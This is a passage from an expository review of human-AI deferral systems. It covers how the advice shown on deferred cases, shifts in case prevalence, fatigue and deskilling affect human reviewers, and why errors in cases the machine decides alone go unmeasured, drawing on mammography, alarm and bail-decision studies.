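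Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran the test closest to a system that closes cases by itself. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, while GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, estimated the probability that each was true. In one design, the system settled statements with an estimate below 33% or above 69% and sent people the rest with its estimate for each. In the other, it settled those below about 40% or above about 67%, and people saw the same figure for every statement they received: 57%, the share of those statements that were true.

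Accuracy over all statements, including the automated ones, was 74.9% with the individual estimates and 74.7% without them, a difference well within chance. The AI alone would have reached 73.3%. But when people decided every statement, the estimates raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. The AI's advice is most useful when the AI is confident, and a deferral system never sends those cases to people.

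The experiment also supports Bondi and colleagues' explanation of why the notice helps. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50%. When people decided every statement, though, three levels of advice worked as well as the exact estimate.

### Effects on the next case

A message can also change how people treat later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal-finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions among the first six. Both groups received advice on the last two.

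People who rated their own financial skill highly switched to the AI's recommendation on 53.3% of the last two decisions if they had sometimes gone without advice, and on 38.2% if they had always received it. For everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The confident participants also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes gave no advice, and Wolczynski and colleagues think this is why these participants remained willing to listen to it.

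The confident group had only 115 people, and the advice was always sound, so following it did no harm. An organisation whose model is sometimes wrong might not want its most confident reviewers to become more receptive to its advice. The result matters mainly for systems that mix advice with deferral, such as fraud tools that show analysts a score, because reviewers using them see advice on only some cases.

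### Choosing the message

A designer can decide whether to show the guess from three measurements on deferred cases. Let a be the share on which the machine's guess is right, g the rise in human accuracy from seeing a right guess, and h the fall from seeing a wrong one. Showing the guess pays if

a · g > (1 − a) · h.

With the camera-trap figures, g is 5.1 and h is 8.7, so the break-even point is about 63%. The machine's overall accuracy is the wrong figure for a, because it mostly reflects easy cases that the reviewer never sees. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the designer should do the same calculation with the expected harm from errors in place of accuracy.

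Reviewers can also give their own answer before they see the guess. *Should I stay or should I show?*, a 2026 paper on learning what to disclose, describes a 2023 method by Ma and colleagues that estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. When the estimate favours the person, the method withholds the AI's recommendation or shows it only after the person has made an independent judgement. Asking for the answer first takes more time, but it records what people thought before they saw the machine's guess, and an organisation needs that record to measure g and h.

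For a task with one question, a short notice that the machine was unsure is a reasonable default, even if its benefit shrinks when every case carries the notice. For a task with several questions, the designer has to stop people from treating the lack of a machine answer as a negative result. A checklist may not be enough, because Jabbour and colleagues' form already asked for a separate judgement on each of the three causes. The message could instead state how often the cases sent to humans turn out to be positive, as the fact-checking system did with its figure of 57%. This could matter wherever positive cases are more common in the queue than in the whole stream, as they were with the camera-trap pictures. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) warns that a queue skewed towards one class may change how accurately people judge it.

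The human accuracy figures used to set the deferral policy have to come from people who saw the message the designer chose. In band C of the five-band example, people are only two percentage points more accurate than the machine. If the message lowered their accuracy by more than that, the machine should decide those cases instead, even though neither the model nor the cases had changed.

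## How people change when they see only hard cases

Besides learning about individual cases from messages, reviewers learn what to expect in general from the mix of easy and hard, positive and negative cases in their queue. A different mix could change how readily they call a case positive, how tired they get, and which skills they keep. Most of the evidence comes from people who were not reviewing cases deferred by an AI system.

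### More positives in the queue

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, calculated how the prevalence of cancer in radiologists' queues would change if software cleared the mammograms with the lowest risk scores. They used 114,229 past screening mammograms from one American site, of which 864 (0.76%) were followed by cancer within a year. If the software cleared three-quarters of the mammograms, 641 cancers would remain among the other 29,009, a prevalence of 2.2%. If it cleared 36%, prevalence would rise only to 1.1%.

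Software that clears three-quarters of all cases can at most quadruple the prevalence of cancer among those left for humans, and only if it never clears a cancer. For half the women in the queue to have cancer, it would have to clear more than 98% of the mammograms. Many experiments on prevalence set it at 50%, so they test a much bigger change than a screening programme would normally make.

Prevalence rises here because the software closes only negative cases. If a system also closes the cases it is confident are positive, prevalence in the queue can rise or fall. With accurate probabilities and cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.8, between 20% and 80% of the deferred cases will be positive, whatever the share in the whole stream. Prevalence would therefore be higher in the queue than in the stream if 5% of the stream were positive, and lower if 90% were.

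### Why people miss rare things

In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched displays for a target. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, they missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

Psychologists explain this with signal detection theory, which distinguishes sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person can tell positives from negatives, and the criterion is how much evidence the person demands before saying "positive". In radiology, "sensitivity" usually means the share of diseased cases that the reader finds, which depends on both d′ and the criterion.

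Suppose each mammogram gives a radiologist an impression of suspicion, x. For healthy women, x follows a bell curve centred on 0. For women with cancer, the curve has the same width but its centre is at 2, so d′ is 2. The curves overlap, and a radiologist has to pick a criterion somewhere in the overlap. If p is the prevalence, the choice that does least harm on average is to recall a woman when

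(likelihood of x given cancer) / (likelihood of x given no cancer) ≥ (1 − p)/p × (harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss).

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion at a prevalence of 0.76% is about 1.48. The radiologist then misses 30% of cancers and recalls 7% of healthy women. At a prevalence of 2.2%, the best criterion drops to about 0.94, and the radiologist, with the same eyesight and knowledge, misses 14% of cancers and recalls 17% of healthy women.

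This shift would lower the radiologist's accuracy as ordinarily measured. In a queue of 1,000 cases with 22 cancers, it would prevent three or four misses but add about 100 false alarms, raising total errors from about 74 to 173. Weighted by harm, however, the total would fall from 400 to about 329, so the radiologist would be doing better. A learning-to-defer system that weights all errors equally would rate the radiologist as much less reliable and start sending them fewer cases.

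Real people do demand more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a prevalence of 1% to 30% with one of about half. The average shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity did not change reliably, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

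The average is probably too high. Small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. More than half of the eligible comparisons were left out because they lacked the necessary data. Some experiments find no effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even novices did not miss more lesions when lesions were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

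A bigger problem for triage is that Caruso and colleagues compared prevalences at least 25 percentage points apart, while prevalence in a screening queue might change by only one or two. Their fitted line relates the shift to the difference in percentage points, so it would predict almost no shift for such a small change. The formula above uses the ratio of positives to negatives, so it predicts a sizeable shift. Wolfe's figures fit the ratio better, since misses rose more when prevalence fell from 10% to 1% than when it fell from 50% to 10%. If the same pattern held between the measured prevalences, raising prevalence from 1% to 3% would cut misses from 30% to about 23%.

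### Radiologists with more cancers to find

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, studied the effect of prevalence in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They added the cases slowly, so prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the radiologists reported noticing them. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours.

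*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested conditions closer to a triaged queue. The researchers took 758 mammograms that Swedish radiologists had read in ordinary screening, half from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, and gave them to three other radiologists as one list. They did not tell these radiologists how many of the women had cancer. In both the original screening and the experiment, two people read each mammogram and a discussion settled any case that either had flagged.

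| Readings | Women with cancer | Cancers missed | False alarms among healthy women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, clinic | About 1% | 30% | 20% |
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory | 50% | 12% | 27% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, original screening | Ordinary screening level | 39% | 2% |
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, experiment | 50% | 19% | 33% |

Radiologists in both studies missed far fewer cancers when cancer was common. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that Evans's radiologists missed in the clinic. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

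A change of criterion can't explain all of this. Under the equal bell curves described above, a pure shift large enough to cut misses from 30% to 12% would have raised false alarms in Evans's study to about 42%. The actual rate was lower, so the radiologists may also have concentrated harder in the laboratory. In the Swedish study, a pure shift would have raised false alarms only to about 6%, but they rose to 33%. The second group of radiologists in that study was apparently worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue. They were different people from the first group, and they had no earlier mammograms to compare, no biopsy history and no record of symptoms. The rise from 2% to 33% therefore greatly overstates the effect of prevalence alone.

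Neither study tests the effect of seeing only hard cases. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues chose the healthy women at random, whereas a machine that clears the obviously healthy ones would leave the radiologist with healthy women whose mammograms look suspicious. That could cause more false alarms than these experiments suggest, even at a modest prevalence.

### What a shift would be worth

Bernstein and colleagues use their American data to ask whether radiologists could make up for the cancers that the software clears by catching more of the rest. If the software cleared 36% of mammograms, it would clear 30 cancers that the radiologists had originally caught. The mammograms left for them would include 129 cancers that they had originally missed, and they would have to find 30 of these, just under a quarter, to keep the total number of cancers caught the same.

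Bernstein and colleagues try values from 10% to 70% and stress that the true share is unknown. A quarter looks optimistic for that queue because prevalence would rise only from 0.76% to 1.1%. If misses fell at the rate seen in Wolfe's laboratory, radiologists would find only a little over a tenth of the 129 missed cancers. If the software cleared three-quarters of the mammograms, the radiologists' criterion would shift more, but the software would clear 141 cancers that radiologists had caught. That would be a net loss even if radiologists found all 66 missed cancers left in the queue.

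The outlook for false alarms is better. At the higher coverage, the software would clear 5,803 healthy women whom radiologists had recalled. Radiologists had recalled 3,373 of the 28,368 healthy women left in the queue, or 12%. That rate would have to rise to 32% to cancel out the reduction in false alarms. The Swedish radiologists reached 33%, but half the women they assessed had cancer, and they didn't have the patients' records.

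Reviewers may also keep using the criterion they adopted in the queue when they move to other work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to correct the tendency to miss rare targets. The only one that worked was to mix in short bursts of trials with many targets and tell people whether they were right. People then found more of the rare targets in the ordinary blocks, but they also raised more false alarms. A radiologist who spends the morning on triaged mammograms and the afternoon on ordinary ones might carry over the looser criterion in the same way.

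### When the category itself moves

When examples of a category become rare, people can start to include things they would previously have left out. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some students, who then began to call purplish dots blue that they had earlier said were not. In later versions, people judged neutral faces threatening more often once threatening faces became rare, and rejected ambiguous research proposals more often once unethical ones became rare. Warning people, telling them to be consistent and paying them for consistency did not remove the effect on the dots.

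Triage usually raises prevalence instead. The closest match is the fifth of the team's seven studies, in which blue dots became more common and people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. By analogy, a moderator whose queue fills up with vicious posts might start to let milder insults through. By contrast, the earlier evidence suggests that a radiologist whose queue contains more cancers would become more willing to call something a cancer.

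In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that much of the conflict depends on whether people learn if they were right. They repeated the dot task, with usable data from 51 people, and cut the share of blue dots abruptly from 50% to 10%. When people got feedback after every answer, they became stricter about what counted as blue, and without feedback they became looser.

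Lyu and colleagues suggest that people can track how often they say yes and how often they are wrong. When blue dots become rare, someone without feedback notices only a long run of "no" answers and may compensate with a few more "yes" answers. Someone with feedback notices that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and becomes more careful about saying yes. The experiment tested only falling prevalence, so it is an inference that these effects would reverse when prevalence rises, as it would under triage.

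The kind of task matters as well as the feedback. In searches for a hidden target, Caruso and colleagues found a smaller shift without feedback, but the studies they reviewed did not reliably find a reversal like the one with the dots. So the Wolfe pattern is the better guess for a radiologist looking for a small lesion, and the Levari pattern is at least plausible for a moderator deciding whether a post is offensive enough to act on. Most reviewers get feedback late, if at all, through an appeal or a later diagnosis. Caruso and colleagues found no clear effect from feedback summaries given after a block of trials, but all the evidence came from a single publication.

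These experiments also left plenty of clear-cut cases in the stream when they changed the ratio of blue to purple dots. A deferral system with two cut-offs would instead remove the very blue and very purple dots and leave the person with the middle of the range.

### Losing the easy cases

Easy cases could give reviewers practice, a rest between difficult cases, and a reminder of what an ordinary case looks like. There is little evidence for this, and most of it is about beginners.

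In *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, Hornsby and Love (2014) trained one group of people only on relatively clear mammograms and another on a representative mix. The first group did better on a test that included all kinds, though they had trouble with images very unlike the ones they had trained on. This suggests that clear examples help people learn what separates two categories. But the order of easy and hard examples may not matter much. *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images* compared starting with easy images to starting with hard ones, and found no direct evidence in favour of either.

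Both experiments tested how people learn a category, not whether they remember it. A radiologist with 20 years' experience has already seen thousands of normal mammograms, and neither experiment can show whether she would forget what they look like if she stopped seeing them. The worry is more serious for trainees. If a hospital's software clears the easy cases from a junior radiologist's first day, she will learn from the hard cases that Hornsby and Love's first group did without. The hospital could fix this fairly cheaply by teaching from old cases.

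Comparisons between radiologists offer limited evidence that regularly seeing normal cases helps them recognise such cases. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. The 21 who read mammograms routinely and the seven who did not found almost the same share of cancers, 85% and 84%. The routine readers correctly cleared 66% of the healthy women, compared with 56% for the others. Nearly all screening mammograms are normal, so the routine readers' extra practice is largely in recognising normal ones.

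That is only a correlation, and a small pilot published in 2026 found the reverse. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, radiologists who read up to 20 cases a week correctly cleared 74.6% of healthy cases, compared with 58.8% for those who read 101 to 200. Deferral changes how difficult the cases are, but neither study separates difficulty from the number of cases.

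An organisation could put some easy cases back into reviewers' workload so that they regularly see ordinary cases. If the right answers were already known, the organisation could also measure whether a reviewer's criterion was drifting. Evans and colleagues suggest that their method of slipping known cases into the workload could become a routine quality check. Reviewing these cases would take up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

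### Time and tiredness

Hard cases take longer, so removing the easy ones cuts the work by a smaller share than it cuts the number of cases. *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, by Taylor Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, followed 360 specialists reading mammograms from more than a million women in England. The median reading took 36 seconds, but the mean was 69 seconds because a minority took very long.

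Those two numbers limit how much time software could save by removing the quicker half of the readings. Those readings took at most 36 seconds each, so removing them would cut the caseload by 50% but the reading time by no more than about 26%. The average time for each remaining case would rise from 69 seconds to at least 102, so a manager who kept the old target of cases per hour would be asking people to work about one and a half times as fast. In practice, the cases that software clears won't be exactly the ones people read quickest, so the time saved would be larger and the average would rise less.

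It is much less clear whether people get worse as they work through such a queue. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did not find the decline in attention they had expected from decades of laboratory studies. Across 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, the specialists' ability to find cancers did not change significantly. The share of women they recalled fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th case, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms. They also sped up, from about 74 seconds a case to 55.

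In part of the data, the two specialists who read each batch worked through it in opposite orders, and recall rates fell for both, so difficult cases coming first can't explain the fall. The researchers suggest that during a session the specialists came to need stronger evidence before recalling a woman, much as people do when targets are rare, and stopped searching each image a little sooner. If so, the long run of normal mammograms partly caused the fall. Fewer than 1% of the women had a cancer that screening detected, so the study is strong evidence about ordinary screening but weak evidence about a queue with the normal cases removed.

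Norwegian data show a similar drift but a worse outcome. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, examined 2.9 million readings by their position in a batch. According to a summary by Taylor Phillips and colleagues, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, and correctly detected cancers fell by 5%. *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* (2020), also from Norway, reports that as the day went on, radiologists gradually found a smaller share of cancers and correctly cleared a larger share of healthy women.

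The study of 197 radiologists that Mou and colleagues cite suggests the opposite. The share of healthy cases that the radiologists correctly cleared fell 11 points during the morning, was back up to 81.4% by mid-afternoon, and fell to 74.0% by late afternoon. This looks like tiredness that builds up and lifts after lunch. The share of lesions they found did not change significantly with the time of day.

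These readings took place in workshops where a third of the cases were malignant, a mix closer to a deferral queue than to ordinary screening. Perhaps a long run of suspicious cases makes people quicker to flag a case, just as a long run of normal ones makes them slower. The difference could equally come from the workshop setting, where no real patient was awaiting a result. *Time of day does not affect radiologists' accuracy in Breast lesion Detection*, a smaller test, had 69 radiologists read 50 mammograms, 15 of them abnormal, at set hours from morning to evening, and found no effect on accuracy.

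Difficulty could still make fatigue worse. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* describes digital breast tomosynthesis as more mentally taxing to read than a standard mammogram, with hundreds of thin images instead of four. It also reports that tiredness may affect radiologists differently depending on their experience. But cases can be hard in other ways. A moderator's hard cases may be upsetting, and an insurance assessor's may involve an angry customer. Reading times for mammograms don't show how people cope with either.

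A fixed fatigue curve like the one in FALCON is a guess. Someone setting up a deferral system would be safer reducing the number of cases expected per hour, letting people choose their own breaks, and checking whether errors rise during a session. Taylor Phillips and colleagues recommend uninterrupted sessions of self-chosen length for breast screening, partly because false alarms fell as sessions went on. That may not happen with a queue of suspicious cases.

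### Skill over months

People may not regain unused skills as easily as they recover from tiredness. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones.

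The comparison was observational and had no control group of centres that never introduced AI. Critics have pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose over the same period, so a heavier workload might explain part of the fall. The patients might also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

Even if the software did cause the decline, the colonoscopy result is rather indirect evidence about deferral, because the software worked alongside the doctor in the same examination. A doctor who gets used to seeing a box around each polyp may search less actively when the box is missing, whereas a reviewer who receives only deferred cases still has to do the whole job on each one.

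Deferral might cause a narrower loss, because people would keep practising the hard cases and stop practising only the easy ones. That does little harm while the machine is running. When it fails, or when an organisation withdraws it after a bad audit, the same people have to handle every case again, at the ordinary speed and with the ordinary prevalence of positives. They might then call too many cases positive, at least until they readjusted their threshold for calling a case positive. There would also be fewer of them if the organisation had cut staff to match the smaller queue.

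### What people may gain

People may plausibly improve when a machine takes the easy work. Bernstein and colleagues list three reasons why radiologists might do better on the remaining cases: there are fewer of them, a larger share are positive, and the radiologist knows that software selected them. The evidence on prevalence supports the second reason, at least for missed cancers.

Spending more time on each case could also help. Caruso and colleagues describe a model in which people have one threshold for calling something a target and another for giving up the search. When targets are rare, people tend to give up sooner. A queue with more positives might therefore lead people to look longer, and they could then find cancers that a change of criterion alone would miss. An organisation gets this benefit only if it leaves reviewers some of the time the machine saves. If it uses all of that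 time to cut staff, each remaining reviewer will work the same hours as before on harder cases.

Specialising should also give people more practice with the cases that are most worth getting right. A fraud analyst who sees 50 doubtful purchases a day will meet more unusual schemes in a month than one who spends most of the day approving routine grocery purchases. But practice helps most when people find out whether they were right, and with deferred cases they often find out late or never. Without that feedback, an analyst may only become more confident while making the same mistakes.

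The English specialists did not miss more cancers after two hours of reading mammograms that were nearly all normal, which weakens the argument that dull work makes people careless. Removing the normal mammograms might therefore improve attention less than supporters hope.

Bernstein and colleagues want an experiment in which radiologists read the same cases without AI and then behind software set to several thresholds. That would directly measure the change in criterion at the prevalences a real system would produce, but it would be too short to show changes in skill. To measure those changes, an organisation would have to randomly assign some reviewers to a queue of deferred cases and others to a mixed queue, keep them there for months, and test both groups on the same hidden set of easy and hard cases.

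## Cases that no human sees

However skilled and attentive reviewers are, they can affect only the cases they receive. The closest research on the cases the system decides alone comes from studies of alarms, because pilots and plant operators also have to decide what to do when no alarm goes off.

### Compliance and reliance

In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a simulated production task and a warning indicator whose reliability varied. The students took some account of how reliable the warnings were, but they kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. Meyer suggested that people may trust such a system in two separate ways. Compliance means acting when an automated aid raises an alarm, as when a night guard runs to the door because the burglar alarm sounds. Reliance means taking no action, and not checking,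 when the aid stays silent, as when the guard reads a book because the alarm is quiet.

Meyer argued in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) that compliance, or acting when an alarm sounds, should depend only on how often alarms are right, and that reliance, or not acting when the alarm is silent, should depend only on how often silence is right. If a burglar alarm never misses a burglar but often goes off for cats, a guard should doubt its alarms but can still relax when it is silent.

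Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found roughly this pattern in two experiments with 32 and 24 people. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with the help of an imperfect alarm. They handled failures worse when the alarm gave false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures, presumably because they spent more time checking the instruments. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the responses to the two kinds of error were "relatively independent".

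*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal article 2007) cast doubt on this with a more sensitive experiment. Its 32 students had two equally important tasks, controlling a drifting ball with a joystick and pressing a key whenever a gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. The gauge was deliberately hard to read. Students had to combine two readings and compare the result with a range that changed every 30 seconds. Some students had an imperfect alarm and knew which kind of mistake it would make.

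| Alarm | Failures detected | False alarms | Response time on trials with a real alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s (equivalent trials) |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.37 s |

Misses did not reduce compliance, since students with the miss-prone alarm reacted as fast as those with the perfect one. False alarms reduced it a lot. They also reduced reliance, which Meyer's theory does not predict. The false-alarm-prone device never missed a problem, so students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But on trials when the alarm stayed silent, they controlled the ball worse than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge.

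Dixon and colleagues think this may be because people notice false alarms at once, while they may discover a miss late or never. Someone who notices many mistakes may stop trusting the device altogether. But students in that group also heard an alarm on 72 of the 80 trials, and the noise may have distracted them.

*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested alarms that both raised false alarms and missed threats. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images after seeing a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". When green cues were right 90% of the time, students relied on them if red cues were right 95% of the time, but not at all if red cues were right 75% of the time. The accuracy of the green cues made no difference to how students responded to red ones.

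Students in this experiment learned after every image whether they had been right, so misses were no harder to notice than false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear a miss more. Compliance and reliance seem to be different but linked behaviours, because false alarms reduce both, while misses mainly reduce reliance.

### From the operator to the workflow

The alarm that tended to miss failures detected 8 of the 40. Students using it found about 30 of the other 32 themselves, and took the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing had failed in only 5% of those cases.

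This alarm was far worse than anything an organisation would install, and the students expected it to miss failures. People check much less when misses are rare. But the gauge was on the same screen as the ball, so the students could look at it whenever they became suspicious. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked people's eyes during simulated flights and found that frequent false alarms drew their attention to the raw instruments.

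If the students had been shown the gauge only when the alarm sounded, those with the miss-prone alarm would have seen 8 failures and missed the other 32, however suspicious they became. A reviewer in a deferral system is in the same position, because the system never sends them the cases it is confident about.

When no human sees the confident cases, reliance is a property of the workflow rather than a person's behaviour. Whoever set the threshold made a single decision to rely on the system in every case on the confident side, and reliance stays at 100% for those cases until somebody moves the threshold. If the system also acts on confident positives, for example by deleting posts, compliance is fixed at 100% in the same way.

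An operator who loses trust in an alarm starts to check more, which protects against some of its mistakes. A reviewer who loses trust in a deferral system can complain to a manager or be stricter with the cases in the queue, but neither changes the cases the system has already decided. Some systems let staff open a closed case. A radiologist, for example, might be able to call up a scan that the software has cleared, but she would need a reason to pick it out of thousands and the time to read it.

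### Measures that need a human answer

Researchers usually measure overreliance by comparing a person's judgement before and after advice. The switch rate is the share of cases in which people drop their own answer for the machine's, usually counted where the two first disagreed. For numerical estimates, the weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If an insurance assessor values a claim at £400, sees a suggestion of £600 and settles on £550, the weight of advice is 0.75. It can't be calculated for an automatically decided claim, which has no first or final human estimate. Nor can the agreement rates that Dixon and colleagues used, because there is no human response to compare with the machine's.

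An organisation can still calculate these measures on its deferred cases, and the result may look reassuring. Suppose reviewers in the five-band example see the machine's answer on 3,000 deferred cases and switch to it on only 5% of them. The organisation could correctly report low overreliance on those cases, but it would also have accepted the machine's answer on 7,000 others where no reviewer had a chance to disagree.

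### Who can find a mistake

At 70% coverage, the machine in the five-band example decides bands A and B and gets 65 cases wrong, and no reviewer sees any of them.

The machine's answer would have been wrong on 520 of the 3,000 cases that reviewers receive, or 17%, so reviewers may well think the machine is less accurate than it is. The system avoided all 520 mistakes by sending those cases to them. If the errors in bands A and B doubled to 130, the reviewers' queue would not change.

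A manager's dashboard can show coverage, queue length and how often reviewers overrule the model. It can also count the cases in each confidence band, which would reveal a change in case mix. It can't show a rise in the error rate within a band unless someone finds out the right answers. The manager could estimate the number of errors by adding up the probability of error implied by each confidence score, which is 0.01 for a case with 99% confidence. But the system uses the same scores to decide which cases skip human review, so a new type of confident error would not raise the estimate.

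The people affected sometimes know more, depending on the direction of the mistake.

| Field | The machine wrongly lets a case through | The machine wrongly acts against someone |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | People who see the harmful post can report it | The author notices the deletion and can appeal |
| Online purchases | The cardholder may spot the fraud on a statement | The shopper notices, but the shop may never learn that the purchase was honest |
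| Lending | The lender sees the default | The applicant knows about the refusal, but nobody learns whether they would have repaid |
| Cancer screening | Symptoms or a later scan may reveal the cancer, perhaps after years | Further tests usually show that the patient is healthy |

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that loans that go bad cost the lender money and appear in its records, while wrongly refusing a loan mostly harms the applicant and leaves no record of a mistake. A lender that corrects only the errors it can observe will therefore tend to become too strict.

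Complaints are a poor substitute for a measured error rate. People who don't know that software made a decision may not think to question it, and a patient whose cancer was missed has no reason to complain until the disease is discovered. Even when people do complain, a human may not see it, because Meta's software, for example, can act on some user reports by itself.

A regulator mostly depends on what the organisation has recorded, and can't obtain an error rate that nobody has measured. But a regulator with the right powers could require the organisation to have people check closed cases, or to match its decisions to outside records such as a cancer registry. The reviewers, the manager and the person affected usually can't do either.

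### The selective labels problem

Missing outcomes also make it hard to tell whether a machine would do better than the people it might replace. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that defendant. The cases with known outcomes are therefore not a random sample, because judges have already detained the defendants who seemed least likely to return.

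D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student while advising a company on small loans. When the software would have refused a loan that the officers had made, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid, but when it would have approved an applicant whom the officers had refused, there was no loan to check. Suppose officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applicants and the software would approve 120 of those. Approving them could add anywhere from 0 to 120 defaults. D'Amour describes a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a randomised trial of two human-run procedures can narrow such a range, but not eliminate the uncertainty, because each procedure reveals outcomes that the other may not.

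Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, uses differences between judges. Suppose two judges receive similar defendants, and the lenient one releases 90 out of 100 while the strict one releases 80. The researchers let the model pick 10 more people to detain from the lenient judge's 90. If fewer of the remaining 80 fail to return than of the strict judge's 80, the model has chosen better than the strict judge. The method needs a judge who released nearly everyone. A deferral system with a single threshold has no equivalent of that judge, because no reviewer receives any cases from band A.

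Deferral adds a second gap to the data, because nobody knows what a human would have decided in the cases the system decides, even when an outcome eventually arrives, as with an approved purchase. Leitão and colleagues' objection to retraining on such data applies to monitoring too. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that a model trained only on observed outcomes estimates something different from what its designers intended.

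This could mislead an organisation that retrains the five-band model on the 3,000 deferred cases. Suppose the new model makes 420 errors on cases like these, down from 520, and the dashboard shows an improvement. But its errors in bands A and B rise from 65 to 130, because it has seen no recent examples of ordinary cases. People decide the deferred cases anyway, so avoiding 100 errors there has no effect. The 65 extra errors all take effect because no human reviews those cases, and nobody has labels that would reveal them.

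A system that learns during use can also cut off its own supply of labels. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) tests this with small language models. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time at one confidence level, but all five answers that people review at that level are right, which has a probability of about 8%. A system that estimates accuracy from those five answers alone will put it at 100% and stop sending such answers to people. It then receives no more labels at that level, so it never corrects the estimate.

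The researchers ran such a system 100 times on a set of mathematics questions, with 100,000 rounds in each run. By chance, the share of questions it sent to people ranged from 15% to 31%. Its loss exceeded that of the best possible policy by between 11 and 10,658, and the gap tended to be larger in runs that sent fewer questions to people.

The proposed remedy is to assume the worst accuracy still consistent with the record. For a run of that length, the formula estimates accuracy at only about 6% after five right answers out of five, and it takes 63 right answers in a row to reach 80%. On the mathematics questions, this method cut the average extra cost from about 1,140 to 300. But once the estimate is high enough, the cautious system also stops deferring to humans. The method assumes that accuracy at each level never changes, so it offers little protection if the model gets worse later.

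In content moderation, Lykouris and Weng point out that a rule that sends a post to a human only when review would improve the decision on that post doesn't account for how the label could improve the model's later decisions. Their algorithm therefore also selects posts whose labels would be useful in future, one at a time, and moves each to the front of the review queue.

### The case for leaving confident cases unread

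Lykouris and Weng cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts per reviewer each month. Facebook could not plausibly hire enough people to read them all. Even in fields where people could read every case, such as breast screening, there are good reasons to think they shouldn't.

Automation bias can't affect a case that no human reads. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes. If a reviewer approves thousands of confident answers a day while barely looking at them, the organisation pays for a check it isn't getting. It may also blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. When a decision is openly automatic, responsibility at least stays with the people who chose the threshold.

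People are also more likely to overlook an abnormality in confident cases, because nearly all of those cases are normal. Wolfe and colleagues found in the laboratory that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

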